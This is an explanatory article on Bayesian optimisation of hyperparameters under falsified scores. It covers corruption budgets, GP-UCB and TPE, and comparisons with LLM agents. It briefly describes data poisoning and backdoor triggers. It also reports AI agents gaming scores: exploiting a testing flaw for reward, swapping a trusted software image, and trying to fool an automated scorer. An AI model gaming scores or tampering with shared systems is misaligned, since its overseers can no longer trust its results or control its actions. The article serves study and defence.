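# Bayesian optimisation of hyperparameters when the scores are manipulated

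## How are hyperparameters chosen, and who could falsify the scores?

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding the best settings of a system when each test is slow or expensive. Chemists use it to search for drugs, roboticists to adjust controllers, and machine-learning engineers to choose the settings of a training run. The method fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores of past tests, then tries the settings that look most promising under that model. It relies entirely on those scores, and since about 2020 theorists have studied what happens when someone falsifies some of them.

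### Tuning an image classifier

Suppose a team wants to train a neural network to sort photographs into ten classes. Training makes many small corrections to the numbers inside the network, called weights. The learning rate sets the size of each correction. Training is slow if the rate is too small and never settles if it is too large. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, which makes the network less likely to memorise individual photographs. The learning rate and weight decay are hyperparameters because the team has to set them before training, which doesn't adjust them. One complete choice of values, such as a learning rate of 0.1 with a weight decay of 0.0005, is called a configuration.

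Suppose the team has 60,000 labelled photographs. It trains the network on 45,000 (the training set) and compares configurations on another 5,000 (the validation set). It leaves the last 10,000 (the test set) unused until it has chosen a configuration. If the team compares fifty configurations, the one with the highest validation score probably got there partly by luck, so that score is likely to overstate how well it performs on new photographs. The team needs the test set to estimate by how much.

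An evaluation consists of training the network once with one configuration and then measuring its score, which here is the share of validation photographs the network labels correctly. The objective is the function that maps each configuration to its score, and tuning is the search for the configuration with the highest score.

Grid search is the simplest method. The team lists, for example, seven learning rates and seven weight decays and runs all 49 combinations. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters, so five hyperparameters at seven values each require 16,807 runs. Random search draws each configuration at random from the same ranges and stops when the budget runs out. In 49 runs it tries 49 different learning rates, while the grid tries only seven. This is an advantage if the learning rate matters a great deal and weight decay hardly matters.

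Neither method uses any score until the runs are over, so someone who falsifies a result in a grid search can change only which configuration wins. Bayesian optimisation uses each score to choose the next configuration. This usually saves runs, but it means a false score also changes which configurations are tested. The saving matters because finding competitive training settings for LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights that is small by current standards, can take up to 20 days of GPU computing, according to *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026).

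### Where a false score can enter

A score comes out of a chain of data, software and people, and somebody could interfere at nearly every link.

The training data is often the easiest part for an attacker to reach, since teams download photographs from public collections and pay strangers to label them. Data poisoning means altering this data so that a model trained on it misbehaves. It may reduce the model's accuracy in general, or it may plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a classifier might label everything correctly until a photograph has a small yellow square in one corner, and then answer "cat". Estimates of how much data an attacker must alter vary widely. Slides on generative AI from NIST, the US standards agency, give about 0.001% of the data as enough to induce failures. Rahaman and colleagues write that conventional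 backdoor attacks need roughly 5% to 10%, while a realistic attacker controls less than 0.1% of an open data source. These estimates need not conflict, because making a generative system fail somewhere is easier than planting one dependable trigger.

If every run trains on the same poisoned data, each score still correctly measures the network that was trained, so the poison does not falsify the scores in the strict sense. It can still bias the comparison between hyperparameter settings. Wrong labels, for instance, probably do more harm to a network with little weight decay, which is freer to memorise them, so the search would favour stronger weight decay than it would with clean data.

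Tampering with the validation data directly changes the score. The set has only 5,000 photographs, and each accounts for 0.02 percentage points, so someone who relabels fifty of them can move a configuration's score by up to one percentage point. The leading configurations in a search often differ by less than that.

Scores could also be falsified in the measuring code, the script that loads the trained network, counts its correct answers and records the score. Few teams wrote all of this code themselves. Rahaman and colleagues show that a malicious add-on to the software that runs training can read and change the numbers inside a run without being detected by audits of the dataset and the finished model.

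The search tool stores each configuration with its score in a log, typically a file or a small database. Anyone with permission to write to that log can change a result without touching a model or a photograph. Because searches take a lot of computation, teams often start a new one from earlier results, which may be their own, a colleague's or from a published table. Someone could have falsified an imported result months earlier and would need no access to the team's systems now.

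Federated training adds participants whom the team cannot inspect. Several organisations, such as hospitals, train one model together without pooling their data, and each can report how well a configuration did on its own images. If ten hospitals report and the search uses the average, a hospital that understates its accuracy by 0.50 lowers the average by 0.05.

An attacker who shares the team's computers may also be able to falsify scores without forging any numbers, by making chosen runs crash. Tuning software commonly records a crashed run as a very bad score, because some configurations do make training fail and the search should avoid them. A sabotaged run therefore gives a very bad score to a configuration that may be excellent. Software that discards crashed runs avoids the false score, but the configuration stays untested for as long as the sabotage continues.

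All of these routes assume a person with a motive, but increasingly an AI agent runs the experiments, editing the training script, launching runs, reading the scores and deciding what to try next. Such an agent has write access to most of the chain, and its instructions amount to raising a score. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) study coding agents whose users mostly watch a public score improve and seldom check the work behind it. They use "public score exploitation" to mean any shortcut that raises this score but leaves performance on a hidden evaluation unchanged. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a clear example from training, in which an agent tasked with recreating a software package found a flaw in the testing interface, used it to copy the original package and received a high reward.

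In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI models replaced a trusted software image in a shared cache with their own during a cybersecurity test, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other run loaded it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside evaluator's account of the same incident, describes several large joint projects in which agents looked for a general way to fool or tamper with the automated scorer. None of these agents was tuning hyperparameters, so the incident is evidence about agents' willingness and skill more than about this kind of search. An agent running a search would often need less skill to falsify scores, because it already maintains the log and would not have to break into it.

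### The standard model of a false score

Theorists reduce all these routes to one number per evaluation. Han and Scarlett (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Process Bandits*, where "bandit" is the field's name for a problem of repeated choice with uncertain rewards, write the score that the search receives at step $t$ as

$$y_t = f(x_t) + c_t + z_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is the configuration at step $t$, and $f(x_t)$ is its true value, the average score it would get with intact data and honest measurement. $z_t$ is random noise with mean zero. In the classifier, the noise comes from the random starting weights and the random order of the photographs, so two runs of the same configuration get slightly different scores. $c_t$ is the corruption, the amount the attacker adds or subtracts. If a configuration has a true value of 0.930, the noise is +0.002 and the attacker subtracts 0.100, the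 search receives only the total, 0.832, from which the three parts cannot be recovered.

The formula covers lasting tampering as well as one-off false scores. If someone doctors the validation set, the corruption depends only on the configuration, so it is the same every time the optimiser tries that configuration. The search then proceeds exactly as it would with honest scores from a different function. Researchers still judge the outcome by the true value, $f$. They usually measure regret, which is the gap between the best true value available and the true value of the configuration tried.

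An attacker who could change every score by any amount would dictate the whole search, and no algorithm could do anything about it. So the theory needs a limit on the attacker, a corruption budget. Han and Scarlett cap the summed size of the corruptions over all $T$ evaluations:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} |c_t| \le C .$$

Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch (2026) object that a single catastrophic value is enough to exceed any such budget, and the guarantees that depend on it then no longer apply. They are concerned with accidents, such as broken sensors, contaminated petri dishes and failed experimental set-ups, as much as with attacks. They instead limit the number of corrupted scores. At most $T_c$ of the $c_t$ may be nonzero, but those may be arbitrarily large or even infinite.

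An attack can stay within a limit on the total change to the scores but exceed a limit on the number of scores changed, or the reverse. In a search of 200 evaluations, an attacker who lowers every score by 0.01 changes all 200 scores, by a total of 2. An attacker who reports five good runs with true scores of about 0.9 as zero changes only five scores, but by a total of about 4.5.

| Attack on 200 evaluations | Summed size | Number of corrupted scores |
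|---|---|---|
| Every score lowered by 0.01 | 2.0 | 200 |
| Five scores of about 0.9 reported as 0 | 4.5 | 5 |

An algorithm built for $C = 3$ withstands the first attack but not the second, while one built for ten corrupted scores of any size withstands only the second. Crashed runs and edited log rows corrupt a few scores by large amounts, so a limit on the number of corrupted scores describes them well. A doctored validation set or a dishonest participant in shared training can shift every score by a little, in which case only the summed budget might stay small.

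The force of the objection about catastrophic values depends on the objective. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so if reported scores must stay in that range, no single corruption can exceed 1, and a limit of five corrupted scores implies a summed budget of at most five. If the team instead tunes on validation loss, which has no upper limit, one diverging run can report infinity and make the summed budget meaningless. Even for accuracy, the bound helps little, because good configurations often differ by less than 0.01 and a corruption of 0.9 is enormous by comparison.

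What an attacker can do with a budget depends on what they know. Han and Scarlett call an attack white-box if the attacker knows $f$ and black-box if not. Nobody knows $f$ exactly for a new model, since a team that did would have no reason to search. But an insider who has already run the same search comes close, as does anyone who has studied published results for the same network and photographs.

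Whether the attacker sees the configuration before acting also matters. In the model that Ezzerg and colleagues use, the attacker sees $x_t$ and then picks $c_t$, as someone editing the log could. Someone who put bad photographs into the validation set, or planted a result in a published table, had to act before the search began. The distinction matters less for deterministic algorithms such as GP-UCB, a widely used form of Bayesian optimisation, because anyone who knows the algorithm's settings and all past scores can compute the next configuration in advance. Other algorithms choose partly at random, so an attacker may know the probabilities but not which configuration will be drawn. Theorists usually model this by having the attacker commit beforehand to a corruption for every possible configuration. They then count the largest of those corruptions against the attacker's budget, whichever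 configuration is drawn.

An attacker with lasting access to the log is stronger than any of these. In the formula, $c_t$ is fixed at step $t$, but this attacker can revise old scores once it becomes clear which of them matter.

Attackers also have different goals. In an untargeted attack, the attacker only tries to make the search do badly, and succeeds fully if regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of evaluations, as it would if the search never learned anything. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to draw the search into a chosen region of configurations, such as all those with almost no weight decay. Han and Scarlett measure success by how many of the $T$ evaluations fall inside the region.

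If every configuration in the region is clearly bad, a successful targeted attack also produces high regret. But if the region contains configurations within 0.002 of the best one, the attacker can succeed completely while the team ends up with a classifier whose accuracy looks normal, so low regret doesn't show that the search was clean. The number of evaluations inside the region is also an imperfect measure for tuning, because the team keeps only one configuration. A search could spend most of its runs inside the region and still return a configuration from outside it.

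### Other problems called robustness

Papers on Bayesian optimisation use "robust" for several problems in which nobody falsifies the scores. An algorithm that solves one of these problems is not guaranteed to work when scores are false, so it helps to check which problem a paper means.

In one large group of papers it is the configuration that shifts, and the score is correct for wherever it ends up. The team chooses a learning rate of 0.30, say, and a later user with different equipment in effect trains at 0.33. Ma, Chen and Scarlett (2026), in *Batched Kernelized Bandits*, state the goal as finding

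$$\arg\max_{x}\ \min_{\delta} f(x+\delta),$$

the configuration whose value is highest after the worst permitted shift $\delta$. Imagine a narrow peak with an accuracy of 0.940 that falls to 0.850 when the learning rate moves by a tenth, and a broad plateau at 0.930 that falls only to 0.925. This goal selects the plateau. A team worried about falsified scores, and not about shifts, still wants the peak. Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2025), in *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, let an adversary move the configuration during the search itself. The learner finds out where it landed and gets an honest, noisy score for that point. They show that the best configuration can then be impossible to find: with two options worth 0 and 1, a strong enough adversary diverts every attempt to the one worth 0. They therefore aim for a score that is good enough under as many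 shifts as possible. The title of their paper speaks of adversarial attacks, and a reader could easily take it for work on corrupted scores.

The search can also go wrong because the surrogate, the statistical model of the scores, makes incorrect assumptions. Gaussian processes normally assume that similar configurations get similar scores. This assumption fails for image classifiers near the learning rate where training starts to diverge, because a small change there can drop accuracy from 0.90 to 0.10. Ezzerg and colleagues treat such misspecification as a separate line of research, since the scores are correct and the model is wrong. In practice, misspecification can be hard to tell from manipulation, because a real drop in accuracy and a falsified low score both differ sharply from the scores of similar configurations.

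Ordinary noise is the mildest of these difficulties, and standard Bayesian optimisation already allows for it. The noise is independent from run to run, so it averages out. If repeated runs of one configuration typically scatter by 0.002 around the true value, the average of four runs scatters by 0.001. Corruption need not average out. If an attacker takes 0.02 off every repeat, the average stays 0.02 too low however many repeats the team runs. Each repeat does use up some of the attacker's budget, either another 0.02 if the budget limits the total change, or one more of the $T_c$ scores if it limits how many the attacker may change.

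## How does Bayesian optimisation decide what to try next?

A search begins with no scores, so the surrogate cannot choose the first few configurations. Tuning software usually spreads them evenly over the permitted ranges. For example, Ax, a widely used tuning library, starts from a Sobol sequence, a list of points that covers a space more evenly than random draws do (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*). For the image classifier, the software might choose eight pairs of learning rate and weight decay. The team trains the network with each pair and records the score.

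The software then fits the surrogate, which gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every configuration in the ranges. The acquisition function combines each prediction and its uncertainty into one number, and the software looks for the configuration where that number is highest. This search is also an optimisation problem, but a much quicker one than the original, because computing the number takes a fraction of a second and training the network takes hours. The team trains the network with the chosen configuration and adds the new score to the log. The software then refits the surrogate, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

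When the search ends, most software returns the configuration with the highest recorded score. It could instead return the one with the highest predicted score, which depends less on luck because the prediction also draws on similar runs.

In a standard search, the team chooses the surrogate model, the acquisition function and the hyperparameter ranges before the first run. After that, the scores are the only new information that enters the search, apart from any random draws.

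### The Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before any run, it might encode the assumptions that accuracy is about 0.90, give or take 0.02, and that similar learning rates give similar accuracies. Formally, the true values at any finite set of configurations follow a joint normal distribution. Each score narrows that distribution, especially near the configuration that produced it.

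The kernel, $k(x,x')$, sets how strongly the values at two configurations vary together. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $s$ is the spread expected before any run, 0.02 in this example. The length-scale $\ell$ is the distance over which values stay similar. Engineers usually compare learning rates on a logarithmic scale, so that 0.1 and 0.01 are one unit apart. With a length-scale of 0.5, the values at those two rates have a correlation of 0.14, while the values at 0.1 and 0.08 have a correlation of 0.98. Matérn kernels, the main alternative, have an extra parameter that allows for rougher functions.

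The last quantity is the noise variance, $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, which describes how much the scores vary between repeated runs of one configuration. If their standard deviation is 0.002, the noise variance is 0.000004.

After $t$ runs, the predicted score at a configuration $x$ (the posterior mean) and the squared uncertainty (the posterior variance) are

$$\mu_t(x) = \mathbf{k}_t(x)^{\top}\left(\mathbf{K}_t + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2\mathbf{I}\right)^{-1}\mathbf{y}_t,$$

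$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_t(x)^{\top}\left(\mathbf{K}_t + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2\mathbf{I}\right)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t(x).$$

The vector $\mathbf{y}_t$ holds the scores so far, each minus the expected average of 0.90. The vector $\mathbf{k}_t(x)$ holds the kernel values between $x$ and each configuration already tried, the matrix $\mathbf{K}_t$ holds those between every pair of tried configurations, and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. The predicted score is therefore a weighted sum of the recorded scores, with weights that depend only on the configurations.

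With a single run, the matrices become single numbers and the arithmetic can be done by hand. Leaving weight decay aside, suppose the team has tried only a learning rate of 0.1 and the score was 0.930. The table gives the predictions at four learning rates, along with the predictions if the same run had scored 0.830.

| Learning rate | Prediction after 0.930 | Prediction after 0.830 | Uncertainty in both cases |
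|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.930 | 0.831 | 0.002 |
| 0.08 | 0.929 | 0.832 | 0.004 |
| 0.03 | 0.917 | 0.860 | 0.016 |
| 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.020 |

A learning rate of 0.001 is four length-scales away from the only run, so that run gives the surrogate almost no information about it. Closer to the run, the two cases produce very different predictions but the same uncertainty, because the variance formula uses the tried configurations and not their scores. A surprising score therefore reduces the surrogate's uncertainty exactly as much as an expected one. Bogunovic, Li and colleagues (2022) use this property in *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits*. Their search, designed for falsified scores, keeps the standard variance formula and changes only the mean.

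The surrogate's uncertainty is independent of the scores as long as the length-scale, the spread and the noise variance stay fixed. But tuning software normally estimates these from the scores, by choosing the values that make the recorded scores most probable, so a score can indirectly change the uncertainty everywhere. For instance, if neighbouring runs have very different scores, the software may choose a shorter length-scale, which makes the surrogate less certain between the runs.

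### Choosing the next configuration

The simplest rule is to try the configuration with the highest predicted score, but in the example above the search would keep repeating a learning rate of 0.1, which the team has just tried. A rule that always picks the configuration with the highest uncertainty would spread trials evenly across the whole range, including parts that are clearly bad. Since the uncertainty doesn't depend on the scores, the team could write out the entire schedule before training anything.

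GP-UCB combines the two. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, define it as the rule

$$x_t = \arg\max_x\ \mu_{t-1}(x) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x),$$

where $\beta_t$ sets the size of the bonus for uncertainty. The letters UCB stand for upper confidence bound, because the sum is a plausible upper limit for the true value at $x$.

Expected improvement is older and goes back to work by Jonas Mockus and others in the 1970s. It asks by how much, on average, a new run would beat the best score so far, $y^{+}$, counting any shortfall as zero:

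$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \left(\mu(x)-y^{+}\right)\Phi(z) + \sigma(x)\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu(x)-y^{+}}{\sigma(x)}.$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the normal curve at $z$.

Suppose the choice after the run at 0.1 is between learning rates of 0.08 and 0.03. The predicted score is 0.929 at 0.08, with an uncertainty of 0.004, and 0.917 at 0.03, with an uncertainty of 0.016. With $\sqrt{\beta_t}=2$, GP-UCB calculates an upper limit of 0.938 for 0.08 and 0.950 for 0.03, so it tries 0.03. It would try 0.08 instead if $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ were below about 1.

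Expected improvement also favours a learning rate of 0.03, which scores 0.0020 compared with 0.0013 for 0.08. A run at 0.03 is less likely to beat 0.930, with a probability of about 22% compared with 42% at 0.08. But under the surrogate, a large gain is very unlikely at 0.08, while an accuracy of 0.95 is still possible at 0.03. A rule that maximises only the probability of an improvement would have chosen 0.08.

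Srinivas and colleagues compared these rules on random test functions, temperatures from 46 sensors in an office and motorway traffic speeds from 357 sensors. GP-UCB did at least as well as the others on all three. On the temperature data, GP-UCB and expected improvement clearly beat the rest, with no significant difference between the two.

Researchers began applying Bayesian optimisation to machine learning at about the same time. In 2012 Jasper Snoek, Hugo Larochelle and Ryan Adams used Gaussian processes with expected improvement to tune several learning algorithms, and matched or beat human experts' settings. Their paper did much to make the method a standard tool for tuning.

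### Parzen estimators and early stopping

Many engineers who run Bayesian optimisation never fit a Gaussian process. Optuna, a popular tuning library, offers the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), which James Bergstra and others published in 2011. TPE estimates which configurations are typical of good runs, rather than predicting a configuration's score as a Gaussian process does.

It first ranks the past runs and splits them, say into the best 10 of 40 and the other 30. It then estimates two densities, $l(x)$ for how often the good runs used a setting near $x$ and $g(x)$ for how often the others did. From a set of candidates, it picks the configuration with the highest ratio $l(x)/g(x)$. If 6 of the 10 good runs had a learning rate between 0.05 and 0.2, but only 3 of the 30 others did, then $l(x)$ is on average 6 times $g(x)$ in that interval (0.6 against 0.1), and the search will probably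 try a learning rate there next. Bergstra et al. showed that, under their model, maximising this ratio also maximises expected improvement.

The split depends only on the order of the scores. A run with an accuracy of 0.10 and one with 0.89 have the same effect if both fall outside the best ten. In its common form, TPE also estimates the densities for each hyperparameter separately, so it can miss a learning rate that works well only with strong weight decay. But it is fast, and it easily handles hyperparameters that are categories or that exist only when another one has a certain value.

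Early stopping saves computation in a different way, by abandoning weak runs before they finish. Suppose a full run takes 27 epochs, or passes through the training data. The team trains 27 configurations for one epoch each and keeps the best nine. It trains those nine for three epochs each and keeps the best three, trains those three for nine epochs each and keeps the best one, and trains that one for all 27. Each round takes 27 epochs, so the total is 108, while training every configuration in full would take 729.

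Early scores can mislead. A low learning rate often looks poor after one epoch and good after 27. Hyperband, which Lisha Li and others introduced in 2017, reduces this risk by running several such tournaments, some with many configurations and very short first rounds, others with few configurations and longer first rounds. It draws the configurations at random. BOHB, published a year later, keeps the tournaments but draws most of the configurations from a model much like TPE. *Data Mixture Optimization* (2025) has a baseline that combines Hyperband for stopping, expected improvement as the acquisition function, and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) as the surrogate.

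### What GP-UCB guarantees when scores are honest

The cumulative regret adds up the regret of all $T$ runs. If $x^*$ is the best configuration, it is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(f(x^*) - f(x_t)\bigr).$$

Simple regret is the gap between the best possible accuracy and the true accuracy of the best configuration found so far. If the best possible accuracy is 0.940 and four runs have true values of 0.900, 0.930, 0.920 and 0.938, the simple regret is 0.002, and the cumulative regret, which is the sum of all four gaps, is 0.072. Someone tuning a classifier cares mostly about simple regret, since bad runs along the way waste only computing time.

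A bound on cumulative regret still helps, because the best run can't be worse than the average run. If $R_T/T$ shrinks towards zero, the search must have tried a configuration close to the best. But the team may not know which one, because the scores are noisy.

The bound for GP-UCB depends on how much there is to learn about the objective. The maximum information gain measures this:

$$\gamma_T = \max_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\left(\mathbf{I} + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^{-2}\mathbf{K}_T\right).$$

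$\gamma_T$ is the largest reduction in uncertainty about $f$ that any $T$ runs could bring. With the kernel and noise of the earlier example, one run yields 3.3 bits. A second run far away from it brings the total to 6.7 bits, but repeating the same configuration brings it only to 3.8. When the kernel implies a very smooth function, most new runs soon add little information, much like repeats. For the squared exponential kernel in $d$ dimensions, Srinivas and colleagues show that $\gamma_T$ grows no faster than $(\log T)^{d+1}$, ignoring constants. For rougher functions, it grows as a power of $T$.

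They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret satisfies

$$R_T \le \sqrt{C_1\,T\,\beta_T\,\gamma_T}$$

for every $T$ at once, where $C_1$ depends only on the noise and $\delta$ is a small probability of failure that the user picks.

The proof relies on $\beta_t$ being large enough that, with high probability, every true value lies within $\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$ of its prediction. GP-UCB tries the configuration with the highest upper limit, which is at least the upper limit of the best configuration, and so at least $f(x^*)$. The true value of the configuration tried is no lower than its lower limit. The regret of that run is therefore at most the distance between that configuration's two limits, $2\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$. A run can have high regret only where the surrogate was very uncertain, and each such run removes much of the uncertainty there.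 Since $\gamma_T$ caps the total uncertainty that $T$ runs can remove, it also caps their total regret.

The argument relies on the true values staying inside their intervals, which the theorems establish using assumptions about noise and smoothness. In one version, the noise is independent and normal with a known variance, and $f$ is a random draw from a Gaussian process whose kernel the algorithm knows. In another, the noise only has to be bounded and have mean zero given everything that happened before, and $f$ can be any function with a limited RKHS norm. Corruption breaks the noise assumption in both versions because it need not average out.

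The RKHS norm (for reproducing kernel Hilbert space) measures how rough a function is relative to a particular kernel. If a function is a sum of kernel-shaped bumps, $f(x)=\sum_i a_i k(x_i,x)$, its squared norm is $\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j k(x_i,x_j)$. The norm is small for a gentle hill, which takes a few modest bumps, and huge for a sharp change over much less than a length-scale, which takes many large bumps that nearly cancel. A function with a true jump has no finite norm under the squared exponential kernel, so the theorem doesn't cover a classifier whose accuracy collapses abruptly at some learning rate. Bogunovic and colleagues still assume a bounded norm in their work on false scores, and Ezzerg and colleagues allow any of the settings that Srinivas and colleagues covered.

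If $\gamma_T$ and $\beta_T$ grow slowly, the average regret per run falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes about four times as many runs. The rate is this slow because the scores are noisy. De Freitas, Smola and Zoghi (2012) proved in *Exponential Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Bandits with Deterministic Observations* that, for a related algorithm, regret falls almost exponentially fast when scores contain no noise.

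The guarantee describes long searches much better than typical tuning runs, so the case for using Bayesian optimisation on fifty runs has to come from experiments. With 49 possible configurations, 50 runs, the spread and noise of the example and a 10% chance of failure, the bound allows an average regret of at least 0.041 per run, about twice the surrogate's prior spread of 0.02 in accuracy. The prescribed bonus is also very conservative, with a multiplier $\sqrt{\beta_{50}}$ of about 5.4. Srinivas and colleagues found that the search improved when they divided $\beta_t$ by five, which here would reduce the multiplier to 2.4.

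### How it compares with random search and language models

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tuned 14 hyperparameters of a language model with about 50 million weights. Each run lasted five minutes, each method had 24 hours of training time, and they repeated every search three times. They measured bits per byte, the average number of bits the model uses to encode a byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Random search lowered this from a starting value of 0.991 to 0.9873, while TPE lowered it to 0.9768, an improvement nearly four times as large.

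Random search ran out of memory on 56% of its runs, compared with 11% for TPE. Each crash took under 30 seconds, so random search still completed about 250 runs, close to TPE's 280 or so. TPE's advantage therefore came mainly from choosing better configurations. It learned to avoid crashes because the software recorded each one as a score of 100, about a hundred times worse than any real result.

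Language models did badly in this test when they had to stay within the same 14 hyperparameters. An agent built on Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, saw all past results but scored 0.9904, worse than random search. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 that could rewrite the training code scored 0.9770, which is indistinguishable from TPE's score given the scatter between repeats. The best result, 0.9739, came from Centaur, a hybrid in which Opus 4.6 could overrule a conventional optimiser on 30% of the runs.

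A different benchmark gives nearly the opposite ranking. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used 30 published research projects and allowed each method five attempts to improve on a baseline. A score of 0 means no change from the baseline, and 1 means reaching the published result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.305, while a variant of BOHB scored 0.018, random search −0.034 and TPE −0.113.

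The set-up favoured the agents. Five runs give a surrogate almost nothing to learn from, whereas a language model starts with information about which learning rates tend to work. The agents could also read the training logs and a description of the task, while the conventional methods received only configurations and scores. The benchmark counts only the last attempt, even if an earlier one was better, which penalises any method that is still exploring. Scores mattered to the agents too. When Huai and colleagues hid the results of intermediate runs from Qwen3-32B, its score fell from 0.148 to 0.052.

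Brunzema and colleagues help reconcile these findings. They tuned neural networks on LCBench, a collection of recorded training runs, and gave the language-model methods a description of the task. LLAMBO gets configurations directly from a language model. Their own system, Sara, is a language-model agent that can consult a Gaussian process and accept or override its proposals. The table shows the median simple regret over ten repeats on three datasets.

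| Method | Airlines | Covertype | Dionis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol points only | 2.29 | 10.40 | 12.52 |
| Ax (standard Bayesian optimisation) | 1.30 | 3.63 | 3.01 |
| LLAMBO | 1.21 | 3.38 | 4.95 |
| Centaur | 2.78 | 9.36 | 15.57 |
| Sara with Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.21 | 3.50 | 2.60 |

Ax had far lower regret than evenly spread (Sobol) points. Where the language models beat Ax, the margin was small and came mostly from the first few runs, when they tried a region that an experienced engineer would have tried first. That knowledge did not help on a six-dimensional test function with disguised parameter names. LLAMBO's regret there was 1.08, only slightly better than the Sobol points' 1.22, while Ax reached 0.012. Centaur's success with the small language model also did not carry over to these tasks, so a ranking from any one benchmark deserves little weight.

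*Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov, 2025) also found that LLAMBO's language model predicts scores less accurately than a Gaussian process but proposes better candidates than TPE or random sampling.

All of these methods tune within limits that someone has set, and bigger gains may lie outside them. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) compared a Claude Opus 4.6 agent restricted to random search and TPE with an unrestricted version on twenty scientific benchmarks, giving both the same hardware and twelve hours. The restricted agent scored well below the unrestricted one on every benchmark. On PFDelta, it scored 4.6 on the paper's scale of improvement, while the unrestricted agent scored 64.4 by reformulating the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Part of the reason for the gap is that ten of the twenty baselines were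 already well tuned. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) attributes 94% of the variation in performance to the choice of architecture and 6% to hyperparameters, but he studied a single application and used a system he built himself.

### Use in training large models

Most developers cannot carry out a search of fifty runs at full scale. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) estimates that testing just nine configurations on a model with eight billion weights would take about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. It instead tunes models with 100 million and 500 million weights and extrapolates to larger ones. A survey, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), describes other ways to avoid a large search. Maximal update parametrisation scales a network's initial weights and learning rates so that the best settings for a narrow network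 also suit a wide one. The "Step Law" formula gives the learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per correction) from the size of the model and of its training data.

Some researchers also still use plain grid search. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) uses it to set the learning rate, batch size and weight decay of language models with up to about a billion weights.

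Bayesian optimisation is mostly used where each run takes little enough compute to repeat. One example is fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. *A Language-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Efficient LoRA Hyperparameter Search* (2026) tunes LoRA's hyperparameters for models with 7 and 13 billion weights. It scores each configuration after training on part of the data, having found that these scores correlate well with those from full training.

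Bayesian optimisation can also help choose the data mixture, meaning how much text or how many images to take from each source. *MixAtlas* (2026) trains small stand-in models on different mixtures and fits a Gaussian process that predicts their performance from the proportions. It treats the mixtures with highly uncertain predictions as the most informative ones to try next. According to the survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), developers have also used linear models, decision trees and simple formulas as surrogates, and then trained the full-scale model on the mixture that the search selected.

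Some newer tools keep the loop but replace the surrogate. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) introduces LLMTuna, which gives a language model the history of configurations and scores, the training code and any notes, then has the model suggest the next configuration. LLMTuna has one command to suggest a configuration and another to record its score. Both follow Optuna's design, so an engineer can switch between the two tools without changing how scores enter the search.

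## What does one false score do to the search?

In the image classifier example, the surrogate's prior for accuracy has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Subtracting 0.90 from each score and dividing by 0.02 gives a scale on which the prior mean is 0 and the prior variance is 1. If repeated runs scatter by 0.002, the noise variance on this scale is 0.01. The team has tried only a learning rate of 0.1. Under the kernel from the earlier example, a neighbouring configuration with a learning rate of about 0.046 has a value whose correlation with the value at 0.1 is 0.8.

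An unmanipulated score of +1 (an accuracy of 0.92) gives the neighbour a predicted score of 0.8/1.01 = 0.792. The variance there is 1 − 0.8²/1.01 = 0.366, so the standard deviation is 0.605. With an uncertainty bonus of two standard deviations, GP-UCB calculates an upper bound of 2.00, the same as for a configuration far from any run.

Suppose an attacker replaces the +1 with −2, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.86. The neighbour's predicted score falls to −1.584 and its upper bound to −0.37. The standard deviation stays at 0.605, even though the false score has moved the prediction by almost four standard deviations.

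| Learning rate | Correlation with 0.1 | Standard deviation | Upper bound after +1 | Upper bound after −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.19 | −1.78 |
| 0.046 | 0.8 | 0.605 | 2.00 | −0.37 |
| 0.026 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 2.23 | 0.74 |
| 0.013 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 2.16 | 1.56 |
| 0.001 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

GP-UCB would next try a learning rate of about 0.023 after the unmanipulated score, because the upper bound peaks there at 2.23. After the false score, every configuration near the first run has an upper bound below 2.00, so the search tries a configuration far away instead.

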